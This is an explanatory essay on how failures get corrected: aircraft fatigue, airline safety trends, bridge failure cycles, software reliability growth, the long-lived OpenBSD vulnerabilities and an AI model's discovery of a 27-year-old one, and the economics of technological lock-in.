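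De Havilland gave the later Comet 4, which entered service in 1958, a thicker skin and rounder windows. Other makers learned to run fatigue tests on a cabin that had not already been overloaded. Designers also turned to fail-safe structures, in which neighbouring parts can carry the load if one part cracks, giving inspectors time to find the damage. American regulators wrote this approach into their rules in 1956.

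### Fifty years of safer flights

Arnold Barnett, a professor of management science at MIT, measures airline safety by the chance that a passenger boarding a flight will be killed. He and Jan Reig Torra updated the worldwide series in 2024, and MIT News' *Study* gives the results. The last column shows these as deaths per 100 million boardings.

| Period | One death per | Deaths per 100 million boardings |
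|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 350,000 boardings | 286 |
| 1978–87 | 750,000 | 133 |
| 1988–97 | 1.3 million | 77 |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 37 |
| 2008–17 | 7.9 million | 13 |
| 2018–22 | 13.7 million | 7 |

The risk has roughly halved every ten years and is now about 39 times lower than at the start. Barnett finds it remarkable that this pace has continued, since each further improvement should be harder.

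Recent death figures depend heavily on a few crashes. In the two groups of countries with the best records, 153 passengers died between 2018 and 2022, and 123 of them were on one aircraft in China. IATA (2025), the airlines' trade association, counted one fatal accident worldwide in 2023 and seven in 2024. The total accident rate barely changed, from 1.09 to 1.13 per million flights, so a year with more deaths does not necessarily mean that flying has become less safe.

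### How much comes from learning

It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from studying accidents. Barnett's work measures the improvement but does not try to estimate how much each cause contributed. He suggests a combination of new technology (such as collision-avoidance systems), extensive training, and the work of regulators and accident investigators. These causes overlap. For example, a mid-air collision over Cerritos, California, in 1986 led Congress to require collision-avoidance equipment, then a new technology, on US airliners.

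In the group of countries with the worst record, a passenger was 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as in the best group. Airlines everywhere can buy the same types of aircraft, so differences in aircraft probably do not explain most of that gap, even if poorer airlines fly older ones. Training, maintenance, air traffic control and enforcement are more likely explanations. Some lessons from past accidents have apparently not reached the airlines that need them most.

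Langlois and colleagues estimated the 1852 law's effect on steamboat explosions by projecting the earlier trend forward and comparing it with what happened. From 1853 to 1860, the explosion rate averaged about 63 per cent below the projection. When they tested other starting dates, they found no significant break at 1848 or 1850, which supports the view that the law made the difference. But the gap narrowed from 77 per cent in 1853 to 42 per cent in 1860, so the law may partly have brought forward improvements that would have come anyway.

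The older trend had several causes. Boat owners learned from explosions, mechanics steadily improved their methods, and ownership passed to smaller groups with more reason to supervise their crews. Nobody has separated these effects. The steamboat figures suggest that regulation had a large effect once it required a real test, but that much of the improvement would have happened without it.

### When success leads to the next failure

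In 1977, the structural engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study that points to a weakness in learning from failure. According to Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle*, they examined 143 accidents and picked out a series of major bridge failures about thirty years apart. In each, engineers had extended an established type of bridge until something that had hardly mattered in smaller versions became critical.

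| Year | Bridge | Type | What became critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee | Trussed cast-iron girder | Sideways twisting of the beams |
| 1879 | Tay | Truss | Wind load |
| 1907 | Quebec | Cantilever | Buckling of compression members |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows | Suspension | Movement of the deck in wind |
| 1970 | Milford Haven and West Gate | Steel box girder | Buckling of the steel plates |

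In Sibly and Walker's account, engineers gradually forgot both the reasons behind a design method and its limits. Eventually someone, perhaps a little complacent, "simply extended the design method once too often". The inspector who passed the Dee Bridge in 1846 disliked this type of bridge. Henry Petroski, in American Scientist (2004), quotes a historian's view that the inspector virtually admitted approving it because so many similar bridges seemed to be working.

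The failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State shows how a profession can forget a lesson it has learned. Wind had damaged or destroyed suspension bridges since 1818. By the 1850s John Roebling, who later designed the Brooklyn Bridge, was stiffening his decks with trusses and extra cables. This worked so well that by the 1900s designers hardly thought about the danger, and they began to leave out the stiffening to save money and improve appearance. The Tacoma bridge was 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the ratio of the George Washington Bridge in New York. Its deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge.

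Wind had already moved the decks of several recent suspension bridges, and a further warning came when the Tacoma deck began to oscillate during construction. A 1941 article in *The Engineer*, summarised in Excell's *This week in 1941*, reported that nobody had realised that forces known to wreck shorter, lighter bridges would affect one so large. The bridge opened in July 1940 and fell on 7 November in a wind of about 40 miles per hour.

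According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, the official investigation of the collapse found that in stronger winds a twisting movement tended to grow once it had begun. Many people attribute the collapse to simple resonance, but the exact mechanism remains in dispute. As with the doctor pump, engineers could make a repair before settling the theory. They rebuilt the bridge with stiffening trusses.

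Leveson describes a comparable loss of protection in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s. Similar machines had mechanical and electrical interlocks that prevented overdoses. The designers left these out because they thought computer control had made them unnecessary, and the company restored hardware protection only after a series of massive overdoses. People who inherit a design may see the cost of a working safeguard but not the accidents it prevents.

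The thirty-year interval is less convincing. The gaps are 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. If major collapses came at random, with the same chance every year, the chance of four gaps this nearly equal would be less than one in a thousand. But that calculation only applies to a complete list, and Sibly and Walker chose their few cases from 143 accidents, which makes a fairly regular series much easier to find. They offered the timing as a point for discussion and accepted that it could be a coincidence.

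The pattern has also done poorly as a forecast. In the early 1990s Petroski suggested that a major cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from cables running straight to a tower, might fail around 2000, but none did. He later argued that two footbridges fitted the pattern, the Solferino in Paris and the Millennium Bridge in London. They had closed in 1999 and 2000 because they swayed under pedestrians, but neither had collapsed. When a road bridge fell in Minneapolis in 2007, he told Discover that it "might still be in the range", but he later excluded it because the cause was undersized connecting plates. The prediction is very hard to prove wrong if a closure can count as a failure and the date can move by several years.

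The evidence for the mechanism is better, since the histories of the individual bridges support it. But the sample is biased, because Sibly mainly studied failures that came from stretching existing methods to new situations. His cases show that such failures can happen to good engineers using accepted methods. Measuring how often they happen would also require counting the long bridges that stretched a proven design and stayed up. This is certainly not the usual way for a bridge to fail. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* discusses 503 failures, of which only eight happened during construction, as Quebec and the two 1970 collapses did, and the average bridge had stood for 52.5 years.

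### Conditions for successful correction

Engineers could learn from failures in boilers, the Comet and commercial aviation partly because those failures were visible. Boilers usually blew up at busy docks or in factories, and the loss of an airliner is always noticed. The industry and society could also withstand the losses. The two Comet crashes killed 56 people and de Havilland lost its lead in jet airliners, but airlines kept flying and other manufacturers could use the investigators' findings. Leveson warned that computers were beginning to control systems in which even a few accidents might be disastrous, and engineers have much less chance to learn by trial and error with such systems.

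Having many similar units also helped. Farnborough's engineers could destroy one Comet and apply the result to the rest. By the end of the 1830s, western steamboats shared one basic type of engine and boiler, so an improvement on one boat would usually suit another. Large bridges are mostly one-off structures that differ in span, site and proportions, so it is harder to know whether a lesson from one applies to the next.

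Investigators with no commercial stake in the equipment did much of the important work. The Franklin Institute owned no steamboats, and the Farnborough engineers who investigated the Comet crashes had not designed the aircraft. But independence was of limited use until someone could enforce a remedy. The Franklin Institute finished its experiments in 1836, but the steamboat explosion rate fell most sharply after 1852, when inspectors could order changes and had a proper test to apply.

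Enforcement can also spread a poor remedy. Under the 1852 law, the Treasury introduced the Evans safety guard, a controversial device. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) presents it as a failure of scientific technology in the inspection service.

These conditions come from cases that turned out well, so some of them may not be necessary. The two steamboat laws come closest to a test of enforcement, because they applied to similar boats on the same rivers only fourteen years apart. But the comparison is imperfect, because the doctor pump and the widely printed 1849 report both appeared shortly before the second law.

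## How quickly faults are found and removed

Correction can be slow even when every step of it works. Engineers measure its pace as reliability growth, the fall in a system's failure rate as people find and repair its faults. Early repairs usually improve reliability much more than later ones, so a technology can improve for decades and still contain faults from its first version. Software is well suited to testing this because developers keep dated records of their changes, which often show when a fault entered the code.

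### The growth curve

In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, compared the failure records of several kinds of machinery. For each one he plotted the average failure rate so far against the total running time, with logarithmic scales for both, and the points lay close to a straight line. In the 1970s Larry Crow, of the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned this pattern into a statistical model, which engineers now call the Duane or Crow-AMSAA model:

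N(t) = λt^b

Here N(t) is the expected number of failures by time t, λ sets the scale and b describes the trend. The failure rate at time t is the slope of this curve:

failure rate = λbt^(b−1)

The failure rate stays constant if b is 1, falls if b is below 1, and rises if b is above 1, as it might in a machine that is wearing out.

Suppose a new machine fails 20 times in its first 100 hours of testing, and b is 0.6. Failures average 5 hours apart over that period, but they are closest together at the start, and by hour 100 the mean time between failures has risen to about 8 hours. By hour 1,000 the machine will have failed about 80 times, and the mean time between failures will be about 21 hours, only two and a half times what it was at hour 100.

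To cut the failure rate to a tenth of its value at hour 100, the engineers would need about 316 times as much test time (10^(1/0.4)). That is 31,600 hours, or more than three and a half years of continuous running, and they would have to diagnose and repair about 610 more failures. The result depends strongly on b, as the table shows.

| b | Gain in mean time between failures from ten times the running time | Running time needed for a tenfold cut in failure rate |
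|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.0 times | 46 times as long |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 100 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times | 316 times |
| 0.7 | 2.0 times | 2,150 times |
| 0.8 | 1.6 times | 100,000 times |

The value of b depends on the engineers as well as the machine. If a team records every failure but repairs nothing, b will be about 1 however long the team tests, but it will be lower if the team traces causes quickly and repairs them properly. Testing many copies at once also helps if each repair is made to all of them, because a hundred machines build up running time a hundred times as fast as one.

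### Why later repairs achieve less

Duane's line summarises failure records but doesn't explain them. The usual explanation is that a complex system contains many faults, some of which cause failures far more often than others. A fault that causes a failure every day will be noticed within a week, while one that causes a failure once a century will probably still be there after everyone on the project has left. Engineers therefore tend to remove the most troublesome faults first, and each later repair reduces the failure rate by a smaller amount.

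In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984), Edward Adams of IBM estimated how often each known fault in nine of the company's large software products would cause a problem for a single customer. About a third of the faults would each affect a given customer roughly once in 5,000 years. Fewer than 2 per cent would do so at least once every five years.

A product with 100 faults in about these proportions might have 33 of the kind that causes failures least often and two of the kind that causes them most often. Together, the 33 rarely triggered faults would cause each customer about 0.007 failures a year, and the two frequently triggered ones would cause at least 0.4. Repairing those two would prevent about 60 times as many failures as repairing the 33.

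IBM could learn about such rare faults only because so many customers ran the same programs. A fault that one customer would meet once in 5,000 years turns up about twice a year among 10,000 customers. Adams could count only reported faults, so his figures probably understate the share of very rare ones.

He asked how many fixes customers should install as a precaution, since installing them also has drawbacks. For a very rare fault, the drawbacks can easily outweigh the benefit to one customer. Many customers may therefore reasonably leave a fault in place even when the maker knows of it and has a fix ready.

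### An upper limit on the failure rate

In 1996 the reliability researchers Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield showed how to set an upper limit on the remaining failure rate without knowing how often each fault causes failures. Suppose a fault causes failures at random, at an average rate φ, and engineers remove it as soon as it causes one. The fault is still present after running time T only if it has not yet caused a failure, which has probability e^(−φT), where e is about 2.718. Its expected contribution to the failure rate is then φ times this probability, or φe^(−φT).

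The table gives the results for five faults after 1,000 hours of use.

| Average time between failures from this fault | Chance that it is still present | Expected failures per million hours from then on |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | Practically nil | Practically nil |
| 100 hours | 0.005% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 hours | 37% | 368 |
| 10,000 hours | 90% | 90 |
| 100,000 hours | 99% | 10 |

The frequent faults have almost certainly gone, and the very rare ones are almost certainly still there but seldom matter. The worst fault is the one whose average time between failures equals the time the system has already run. In the mathematics, the slope of φe^(−φT) as φ changes is (1 − φT)e^(−φT), which is zero when φ = 1/T. The contribution at that point is 1/(eT), and no fault can have a larger one. If the system started with N faults, their combined failure rate is therefore at most

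N/(eT)

A program that started with 100 faults will have an expected failure rate of at most 0.037 an hour after 1,000 hours, so its mean time between failures will be at least 27 hours. After 10,000 hours, the mean time will be at least 272 hours.

This limit is inversely proportional to running time, so it falls faster than the growth curve in the earlier example. The two are compatible early on, when the actual failure rate is well below the limit. But if b is 0.6 and engineers repair one fault after each failure, the curve would cross the limit once they had found about 61 per cent of the faults. After that, the curve would predict too high a failure rate, because it is based on an endless supply of faults.

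For the result to hold, people must keep using the system in the same way, so that each fault's φ stays constant. They must also notice every failure, and each repair must immediately remove the fault without adding another. Few products meet all these conditions, since their makers usually add features while repairing old ones.

### Old faults in OpenBSD

A security vulnerability is a fault that an attacker could use to break into a system, crash it or steal its data. People often find vulnerabilities by deliberately looking for them, so how quickly a vulnerability is found depends on how hard people look as well as how often it causes trouble in ordinary use.

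In 2004 Eric Rescorla found no convincing fall in the rate of vulnerability reports for three of the four operating systems he examined, and he questioned whether publishing vulnerabilities did much good. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter repeated the test with better data on OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers had long prioritized security. They reasoned that if OpenBSD had not improved, systems whose developers paid less attention to security presumably had not either.

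Ozment and Schechter studied fifteen versions of the OpenBSD operating system over 7.5 years, starting with version 2.3 in May 1998. By November 2005, people had reported 140 vulnerabilities in them. Ozment and Schechter searched old copies of the code to find the version in which each one first appeared, and found that 87 of the 140, or 62 per cent, were already present in version 2.3.

At least 61 per cent of the lines in the last version had not changed since version 2.3, so the old code contained roughly its proportionate share of the known vulnerabilities and was not necessarily worse than the new code. The true proportion of old code was probably higher, because the comparison counted all the code in a renamed file as new.

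Half of the 87 old vulnerabilities took at least 961 days, or 2.6 years, to be found. This is a minimum for the median lifetime because it excludes vulnerabilities not yet found and counts only from the release of version 2.3, although the faults were in the code before that.

The rate of discovery fell, from 58 of the old vulnerabilities reported in the first half of the study to 28 in the second half. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. A standard test for a trend gave some evidence of a decline by the end of the fourth year and significant evidence by the end of the sixth.

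Fitting the growth curve to those two totals alone gives a b of about 0.57, close to the value in the earlier example. But two totals are too few to test the curve's shape, and the May 1998 start date is arbitrary. Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability growth models on the full series of dates, and only one fitted acceptably. In that model, each repair lowers the remaining rate by the same percentage, here a little under 1 per cent. The estimated rate of reports fell from one every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end.

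Under the same model, an estimated 67.6 per cent of the old vulnerabilities were found during the study. If that is right, about 40 were still undiscovered in code that people had been inspecting for more than seven years.

OpenBSD did not meet the condition of perfect repair, because its developers introduced at least 53 vulnerabilities in new or altered code while they were removing old ones. Versions 2.4 and 2.5 had the highest densities, with 33 and 22 reported vulnerabilities per million new or altered lines, compared with 9 per million in version 2.3. Ozment and Schechter point out that version 2.4 added encryption software, which may have attracted extra attention from people looking for vulnerabilities. A high density can therefore mean that the code is poor or that many people have examined it.

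### Twenty-two years of OpenBSD, and nine of Firefox

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the record to 2020 and added the web browser Firefox. They collected 263 OpenBSD vulnerabilities from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 Firefox vulnerabilities from 2011 to 2020. Of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities, 114 were found after the period of the earlier study, or about 8 a year, compared with about 20 a year before.

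They concluded that both systems had become more secure with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones. The improvement seems to have come largely from removing old faults, with less sign that programmers had learned to avoid new ones. Developers of both systems tended to make the same kinds of mistakes, especially in managing memory.

Firefox had almost ten times as many vulnerabilities per line of code as OpenBSD, but those vulnerabilities lasted less time on average. Shi and colleagues suggest this may be because Firefox has many more developers, releases several trial versions and has a mature system for tracking faults. A product's faults can be removed quickly because there are many of them and many people are looking, so the speed of correction is a poor measure of safety by itself.

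One of the study's measures is likely to make recent versions look better than they are. The study estimated how many unknown vulnerabilities a version contained by counting those discovered later. People had fifteen years to find the faults in a version from 2005, but only about a year for one from 2019. The count would therefore tend to fall towards the end of the study period even if the code had not improved. This problem affects the comparison of reports per year less, because that comparison does not depend on later discoveries.

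Estimating how long a fault has existed is also difficult. Shi and colleagues looked at the lines that developers changed to repair a vulnerability and traced when someone had last altered each one. In one OpenBSD case, the repair removed 64 lines, of which 63 were recent and one was much older. The vulnerability had lasted less than four months if dated from the recent lines, but more than eight years if dated from the older one. The newest and oldest lines had the same date for only 38 per cent of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities and 44 per cent of the Firefox ones.

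### Years to find, weeks to repair

The long-lived faults in OpenBSD went undiscovered for most of their lifetimes. Repair after discovery is usually much quicker. In *The Secret Life of CVEs*, Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues (2025) measured this later stage by searching 173 million software repositories for changes that mentioned a CVE number, which identifies a known vulnerability in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. They analysed about 62,800 cases in which a project dealt with a specific vulnerability.

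The median time to a fix was 34 days. A fifth of the cases were still open after 150 days. Most repairs were small, with a median of one change to the code.

Projects with more than 1,000 contributors were slower, taking a median of 68 days compared with 24 to 28 days for smaller ones. Projects in which people made changes in most months took 25 days, and less active ones took 64. The figures do not show why, but large projects may have more complicated code or more people who have to agree before a change goes in.

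The 34-day figure is probably too low. Przymus and colleagues analysed only cases that ended within a year, which excluded roughly a third of the 97,700 they had collected. If all the excluded cases took longer than a year, the median for the whole set would be closer to five months. However, some of those late changes may only have mentioned an old vulnerability in passing, and the method also misses any repair whose author did not record the vulnerability's number.

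Users still have to install a published fix, so a fault can remain in use long after the developers have removed it from their own copy. Shi and colleagues include installation in their account of a vulnerability's life, but they could not measure it because only the users know when it happened.

### A fault that lasted 27 years

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview and a programme for using it to find vulnerabilities in important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found a 27-year-old fault in OpenBSD that would have let an attacker remotely crash any machine running the operating system. It was the oldest fault the company had found with the model by then.

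The fault was in OpenBSD's support for selective acknowledgement, which lets a receiving computer report exactly which pieces of a message have arrived, so that the sender repeats only the missing ones. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) dates OpenBSD's addition of this feature to 1998. The list of changes on OpenBSD's website places the addition between versions 2.4 and 2.5 and records that the feature was on by default.

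The fault was therefore present in 13 of the 15 versions in the 2006 study, but nobody counted it. It would not have been one of the 87 old vulnerabilities, because it arrived after version 2.3. It belonged with version 2.5, for which Ozment and Schechter listed six vulnerabilities. It would presumably have been the seventh, because they included reports of any severity and this fault let strangers crash the machine. Shi and colleagues also missed it in their longer study, which ended in 2020.

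When Ozment and Schechter compared four versions over the six years after each release, vulnerabilities in version 2.5 had the shortest median lifetime, at 445 days. They warned that this figure was based on only five vulnerabilities and on a "gross simplifying assumption" that people had found every vulnerability within six years. The fault that Mythos Preview found had by then survived for more than six years and would remain for another two decades.

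OpenBSD's developers corrected other mistakes in the new feature before they released version 2.5. In 2019 an outside security company found another vulnerability in the feature, and Check Point Research's *TCP SACK Security Issue in OpenBSD* reports that the developers fixed it shortly afterwards. The feature was still unsound after that repair.

The practical danger was limited. OpenBSD (2026) issued a patch in March, about two weeks before Anthropic's announcement. In *OpenBSD 7.9*, an article for the technology news site heise, Plura judges that an attack of this kind had probably never happened, but still considers the discovery impressive. The fault matters here mainly because OpenBSD had careful developers, public code and a long history of inspection. It is reasonable to suspect that less closely examined systems contain more faults of the same age.

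Its long survival fits the formula for the chance that a fault remains. The conditions that would have exposed the fault almost never arise in ordinary traffic, so φ was close to zero and e^(−φT) stayed close to 1 over the years. Someone who reads the code looking for unusual conditions may find the fault quickly, because φ depends on how people use or inspect a system as well as on the fault itself.

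Another of Anthropic's examples shows that code can be run many times without being tested thoroughly. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video, in a line that automated testing tools had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues trace the underlying mistake to 2003, but it became a vulnerability only in 2010, when developers reorganised the code around it. That change broke the assumption of a constant φ, so the seven years of trouble-free use before it were a poor guide to what would happen afterwards.

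### What a falling number of reports measures

The number of vulnerabilities that people report in a year depends on how many exist, how easy they are to find and how hard people look. Ozment and Schechter acknowledge that the reports contain no information about effort. Reports of vulnerabilities in OpenBSD's old code fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second. If people had spent half as much time searching that code in the second half, reports would have fallen to about 29 even without any improvement in the code.

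There is some reason to think the decline was real. By 2006 several organisations were paying for reports of new vulnerabilities and a black market had appeared, so interest in finding them was probably growing. But searchers may have turned from the old code to newly added features such as encryption, and nobody recorded how they divided their time. The fall in reports is good evidence that the old faults had become less likely to be found with the methods then in use, but weaker evidence about how many were left.

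In 2026, Carlini and colleagues ran their search of OpenBSD about a thousand times, for under $20,000 in total, and it produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old fault. The run that found that fault cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be. A person who saw only the number of reports might have thought that OpenBSD had become much less secure, although its code was no worse than the month before.

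Anthropic claims to have found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in this way across many programs. The company has a commercial interest in the claim, and outsiders could not check most of it at the time because Anthropic withheld the details until developers could fix the vulnerabilities. The claim has some support from security contractors hired by the company, who reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of cases.

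Finding faults faster gets them removed sooner only if repairs keep pace. By April 2026, developers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities that Anthropic's team had found. This was partly deliberate, because people were checking the reports before passing them on to avoid overwhelming the volunteers and companies who maintain the software. But delays that used to come mainly from finding faults may increasingly come from checking them, repairing them and installing the fixes.

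Researchers have proposed ways to measure the state of a system separately from the effort spent searching it for faults. Before the OpenBSD study, Schechter suggested an open market in vulnerability reports, where the price would roughly reflect the labour needed to find a vulnerability. A rising price would indicate that a system was becoming harder to break, whether the number of reports was rising or falling. Automated search may offer a simpler measure. A team could run the same model the same number of times before and after a round of repairs, so a fall in new findings could not be due to people losing interest. The comparison would cover only the kinds of fault the model can recognise.

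## How an early choice becomes hard to reverse

People sometimes keep a design they know is poor, even when they know of a better one, because anyone who switched alone would lose by it. Economists have built models of this that are simple enough to check by hand, but they disagree about how often it leaves people worse off than they needed to be.

### Three conditions for lock-in

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, named three conditions that together can hold a technology in place. The parts of a system have to fit each other (technical interrelatedness), the technology becomes more valuable or cheaper for each user as more people use it (increasing returns to adoption), and people cannot recover the money or effort they have invested if they change (quasi-irreversible investment). Any one of these conditions alone is usually too weak to preserve a design for long.

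The first obstacle to reversing an early choice is money already invested in equipment. Suppose an old machine costs £60 a year to run, while a new model costs £40 a year to run and another £30 a year to buy. The owner keeps the old machine because £60 is less than £70. When it wears out, another of the same kind would cost £90 a year in all, so the owner buys the new model. Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, since it lasts no longer than the equipment.

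Interrelatedness does little to prevent a change if the parts are cheap and belong to one person. A workshop owner whose nuts, bolts and spanners all share an awkward screw thread could replace them all with a set that uses a better thread. Increasing returns come closest to causing lock-in on their own. People may stay with a free messaging service only because their friends use it. But they have no investment to write off, so a group that manages to agree on a date can leave together and lose almost nothing.

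An early choice is much harder to reverse when these conditions combine, as they did with railway gauge. Suppose a workshop uses one screw thread throughout, its equipment is expensive, and a tenth of that equipment wears out each year. Every replacement has to fit the nine-tenths that remain. Changing everything at once would mean scrapping equipment with about half its life left on average, and the workshop could no longer exchange parts with neighbours who kept the old thread.

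The investment can be in people's skills. In the 1890s, as David points out, typewriter makers could switch keyboards cheaply but trained typists could not, so the makers adapted their machines to the typists. None of the three conditions depends on the quality of the design, so they can preserve an excellent standard as firmly as a bad one.

### A contest decided by chance

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference for either side of the road. At first they drive on both sides. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone else drives on it too. Which side wins may depend on something as small as a dog running into the road.

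His formal model has two technologies, A and B, competing to replace an outdated one. Users arrive one at a time, as their old equipment fails, and cannot wait. Half of them, type R, prefer A, and the other half, type S, prefer B, but they arrive in random order. Each picks whichever technology benefits them more at that moment, and later adoptions do not change that benefit. Nobody owns either technology or sets a price for it.

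Arthur developed the model further in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Puffert gives a version with the payoffs below, where a and b are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B.

| Type of user | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R | 10 + 0.1a | 8 + 0.1b |
| S | 8 + 0.1a | 10 + 0.1b |

Each type of user prefers its own technology by 2, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. An R user therefore picks A unless B is ahead by more than 20 adoptions. Beyond that point R users choose B as well, so B's lead can only grow. The same applies to A, so if 80 people have chosen A and fewer than 60 have chosen B, every later user will choose A.

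Until one technology leads by 21 adoptions, the lead changes like the running score in a series of coin tosses. From a level start, reaching that threshold takes an average of 441 adoptions (21²). If A leads by k before then, its chance of winning is (21 + k)/42. A lead of one, after the first adoption, gives it a 52 per cent chance, and a lead of ten gives it 74 per cent. An observer who knew every payoff but not the order of arrival could not predict at the start which technology would win.

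Lock-in depends on payoffs rising with adoption. If payoffs stayed constant, R users would always choose A and S users would always choose B, and each technology would end up with about half the market. If each adoption lowered a technology's payoff by 0.1, both types of user would choose the other technology once one led by more than 20 adoptions, which would bring the shares back together.

Lock-in also becomes more expensive to undo as A's lead grows. When A leads by 21, a payment of slightly more than 0.1 would persuade the next S user to choose B. When A leads by 100, an S user would need more than 8 and an R user more than 12. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies would not easily change such an outcome.

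### How a worse technology can win

In that contest, neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur also considered identical users choosing between technologies that improve at different rates. The next user gets a return of 10 + 0.1n from A or 4 + 0.3n from B, where n is the number of people who have already chosen the technology in question.

| Earlier adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 90 |
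|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 31 |

The first user chooses A because its payoff is 10, compared with 4 for B. The second also chooses A, whose payoff has risen to 10.1 while B's is still 4. No one ever adopts B, although after more than 30 adoptions it would give each new user a higher payoff than A does after the same number. Over 100 users, the payoffs would total 1,495 if everyone chose A and 1,885 if everyone chose B.

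The early users would still do worse with B, and B's total catches up with A's only at the 61st user. A group that wanted the larger total would need a way to compensate the early users.

Chance has no role here, because the users are identical and the result is the same whatever order they choose in. Liebowitz and Margolis report that Arthur himself made this point. In the familiar story of lock-in, an accident leaves everyone with an inferior technology. A model that combines features of both contests, with different kinds of user and different rates of improvement, can produce this outcome, but neither contest does on its own.

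### Foresight and ownership

Liebowitz and Margolis object that the users in Arthur's model know very little and that nobody in it would profit from helping them. They consider two interpretations of the payoffs for identical users.

On one reading of the table, everyone's payoff keeps rising as later users join, as in a communications network. If people know the table and expect well over 30 users, they will all do better if everyone chooses B, and nobody will then want to leave it. But everyone choosing A is also stable, since a lone user of B would get only 4. To settle on B, people must therefore trust one another to choose it, as well as know the payoffs. David noted in 1985 that a system can win merely because buyers expect it to, and Arthur found in 1989 that rational expectations can make lock-in worse.

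Arthur meant that each user's payoff is settled at the moment of adoption. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that everyone would then rather wait for others to go first. Arthur rules this out by assuming that users cannot do without working equipment. Liebowitz and Margolis think a more realistic solution is for someone to own the technology. They compare the technologies to two sites where firms benefit from being close together. Someone who owned the land at the better site could offer low rents to the first arrivals and recover the money from later ones. A patent or copyright could let the owner of a technology do much the same.

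Using the figures for identical users, this might be cheap. A sponsor of B would have to pay the first user 6 to match A, the second 5.7, and so on down to 0.3 for the twentieth, a total of 63 units. The next user would get 10 from B without help, the same as from A. After that, the sponsor could charge each new user up to the extra value B offers over A. Ignoring interest, it could recover the whole 63 by the 41st user and be 885 ahead by the hundredth.

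An owner of A could respond with its own subsidies. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that, with 100 users, A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 on inducements and B's owner up to 2,090. The second figure seems to be a slip, because their table gives 1,750. Either way, B's owner could still outbid A's.

The longer the sponsor waits, the more it costs to rescue B. The table below assumes that A's existing users keep it and that the sponsor wins every new user for B.

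| Users who have already chosen A | Newcomers who need a subsidy | Total subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 63 |
| 50 | 37 | 207 |
| 100 | 54 | 435 |

The sponsor also has to predict how B will improve. If B's payoff rose by only 0.1 with each adoption, the sponsor would have to subsidise 60 users, at a cost of 183, and would not recover the money until the 121st user. After five adoptions, B's payoff would be 5.5 if it were improving quickly and 4.5 if it were improving slowly. Because payoffs from a new technology vary from user to user, the sponsor could easily mistake one case for the other.

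Even firms that look ahead and compete on price may pass over a better technology. Pérez and Ponce (2013), in *Disruption costs, learning by doing, and the choice of technology*, model a firm whose new technology disrupts its work at first and improves only as the firm makes sales. A rival that expects to profit from the firm's weakness can take the buyers the firm needs in order to learn. The firm may then refuse a technology that would leave some people better off and nobody worse off, or prefer a less valuable one that brings returns sooner. More competition leads to more adoption in their model, so the result is not simply evidence against markets.

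### When lock-in counts as a failure

Liebowitz and Margolis divide path dependence into three degrees, according to the harm it does and whether anyone could have avoided that harm. Identical users choosing between A and B can illustrate all three.

- First degree: an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. If only 20 people will ever need the technology, A is the better choice and keeping it costs them nothing.
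- Second degree: the choice proves inferior, but nobody could have known at the time. A hundred people choose A before anyone has discovered how quickly B would improve.
- Third degree: a better outcome was feasible and someone knew enough to bring it about, yet it did not happen. Somebody knows B's payoffs and could organise the users at a reasonable cost, but the users still end up with A.

Liebowitz and Margolis count path dependence as a market failure only in its third degree, where the inefficient outcome was avoidable. In 1995 they wrote that nobody had convincingly documented such a case. If a better standard would bring 80 units of benefit but cost 100 to introduce, they would call staying with the old one efficient.

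Puffert replies that people usually lack the foresight to avoid these outcomes, which would put most of the disputed cases in the second degree. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, adds that pioneers generally act deliberately and to make a profit, but fail to imagine what others will build around their work. For example, the IBM engineers who rushed out a personal computer were not thinking about the memory needed to run a word processor and a spreadsheet together.

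The two sides therefore disagree less about the facts than their tone suggests. Excusing mistakes that nobody could have foreseen is reasonable when judging a market or assigning blame. It matters less when explaining why an early imperfection persists, because a second-degree mistake inconveniences users just as much as a foreseeable one.

David has a stronger objection to the third degree as it applies to the present. It describes people who stay even though they know they would gain by moving, after all the costs of arranging the move. Rational people would already have left, so such cases are bound to be scarce, and their scarcity is weak evidence that lock-in does little harm. He also argues that an earlier decision might have avoided the cost of moving. In the example of the better standard, staying with the existing one is now sensible, but people would be 80 units better off if they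 had adopted the better one at the start, at no extra cost.

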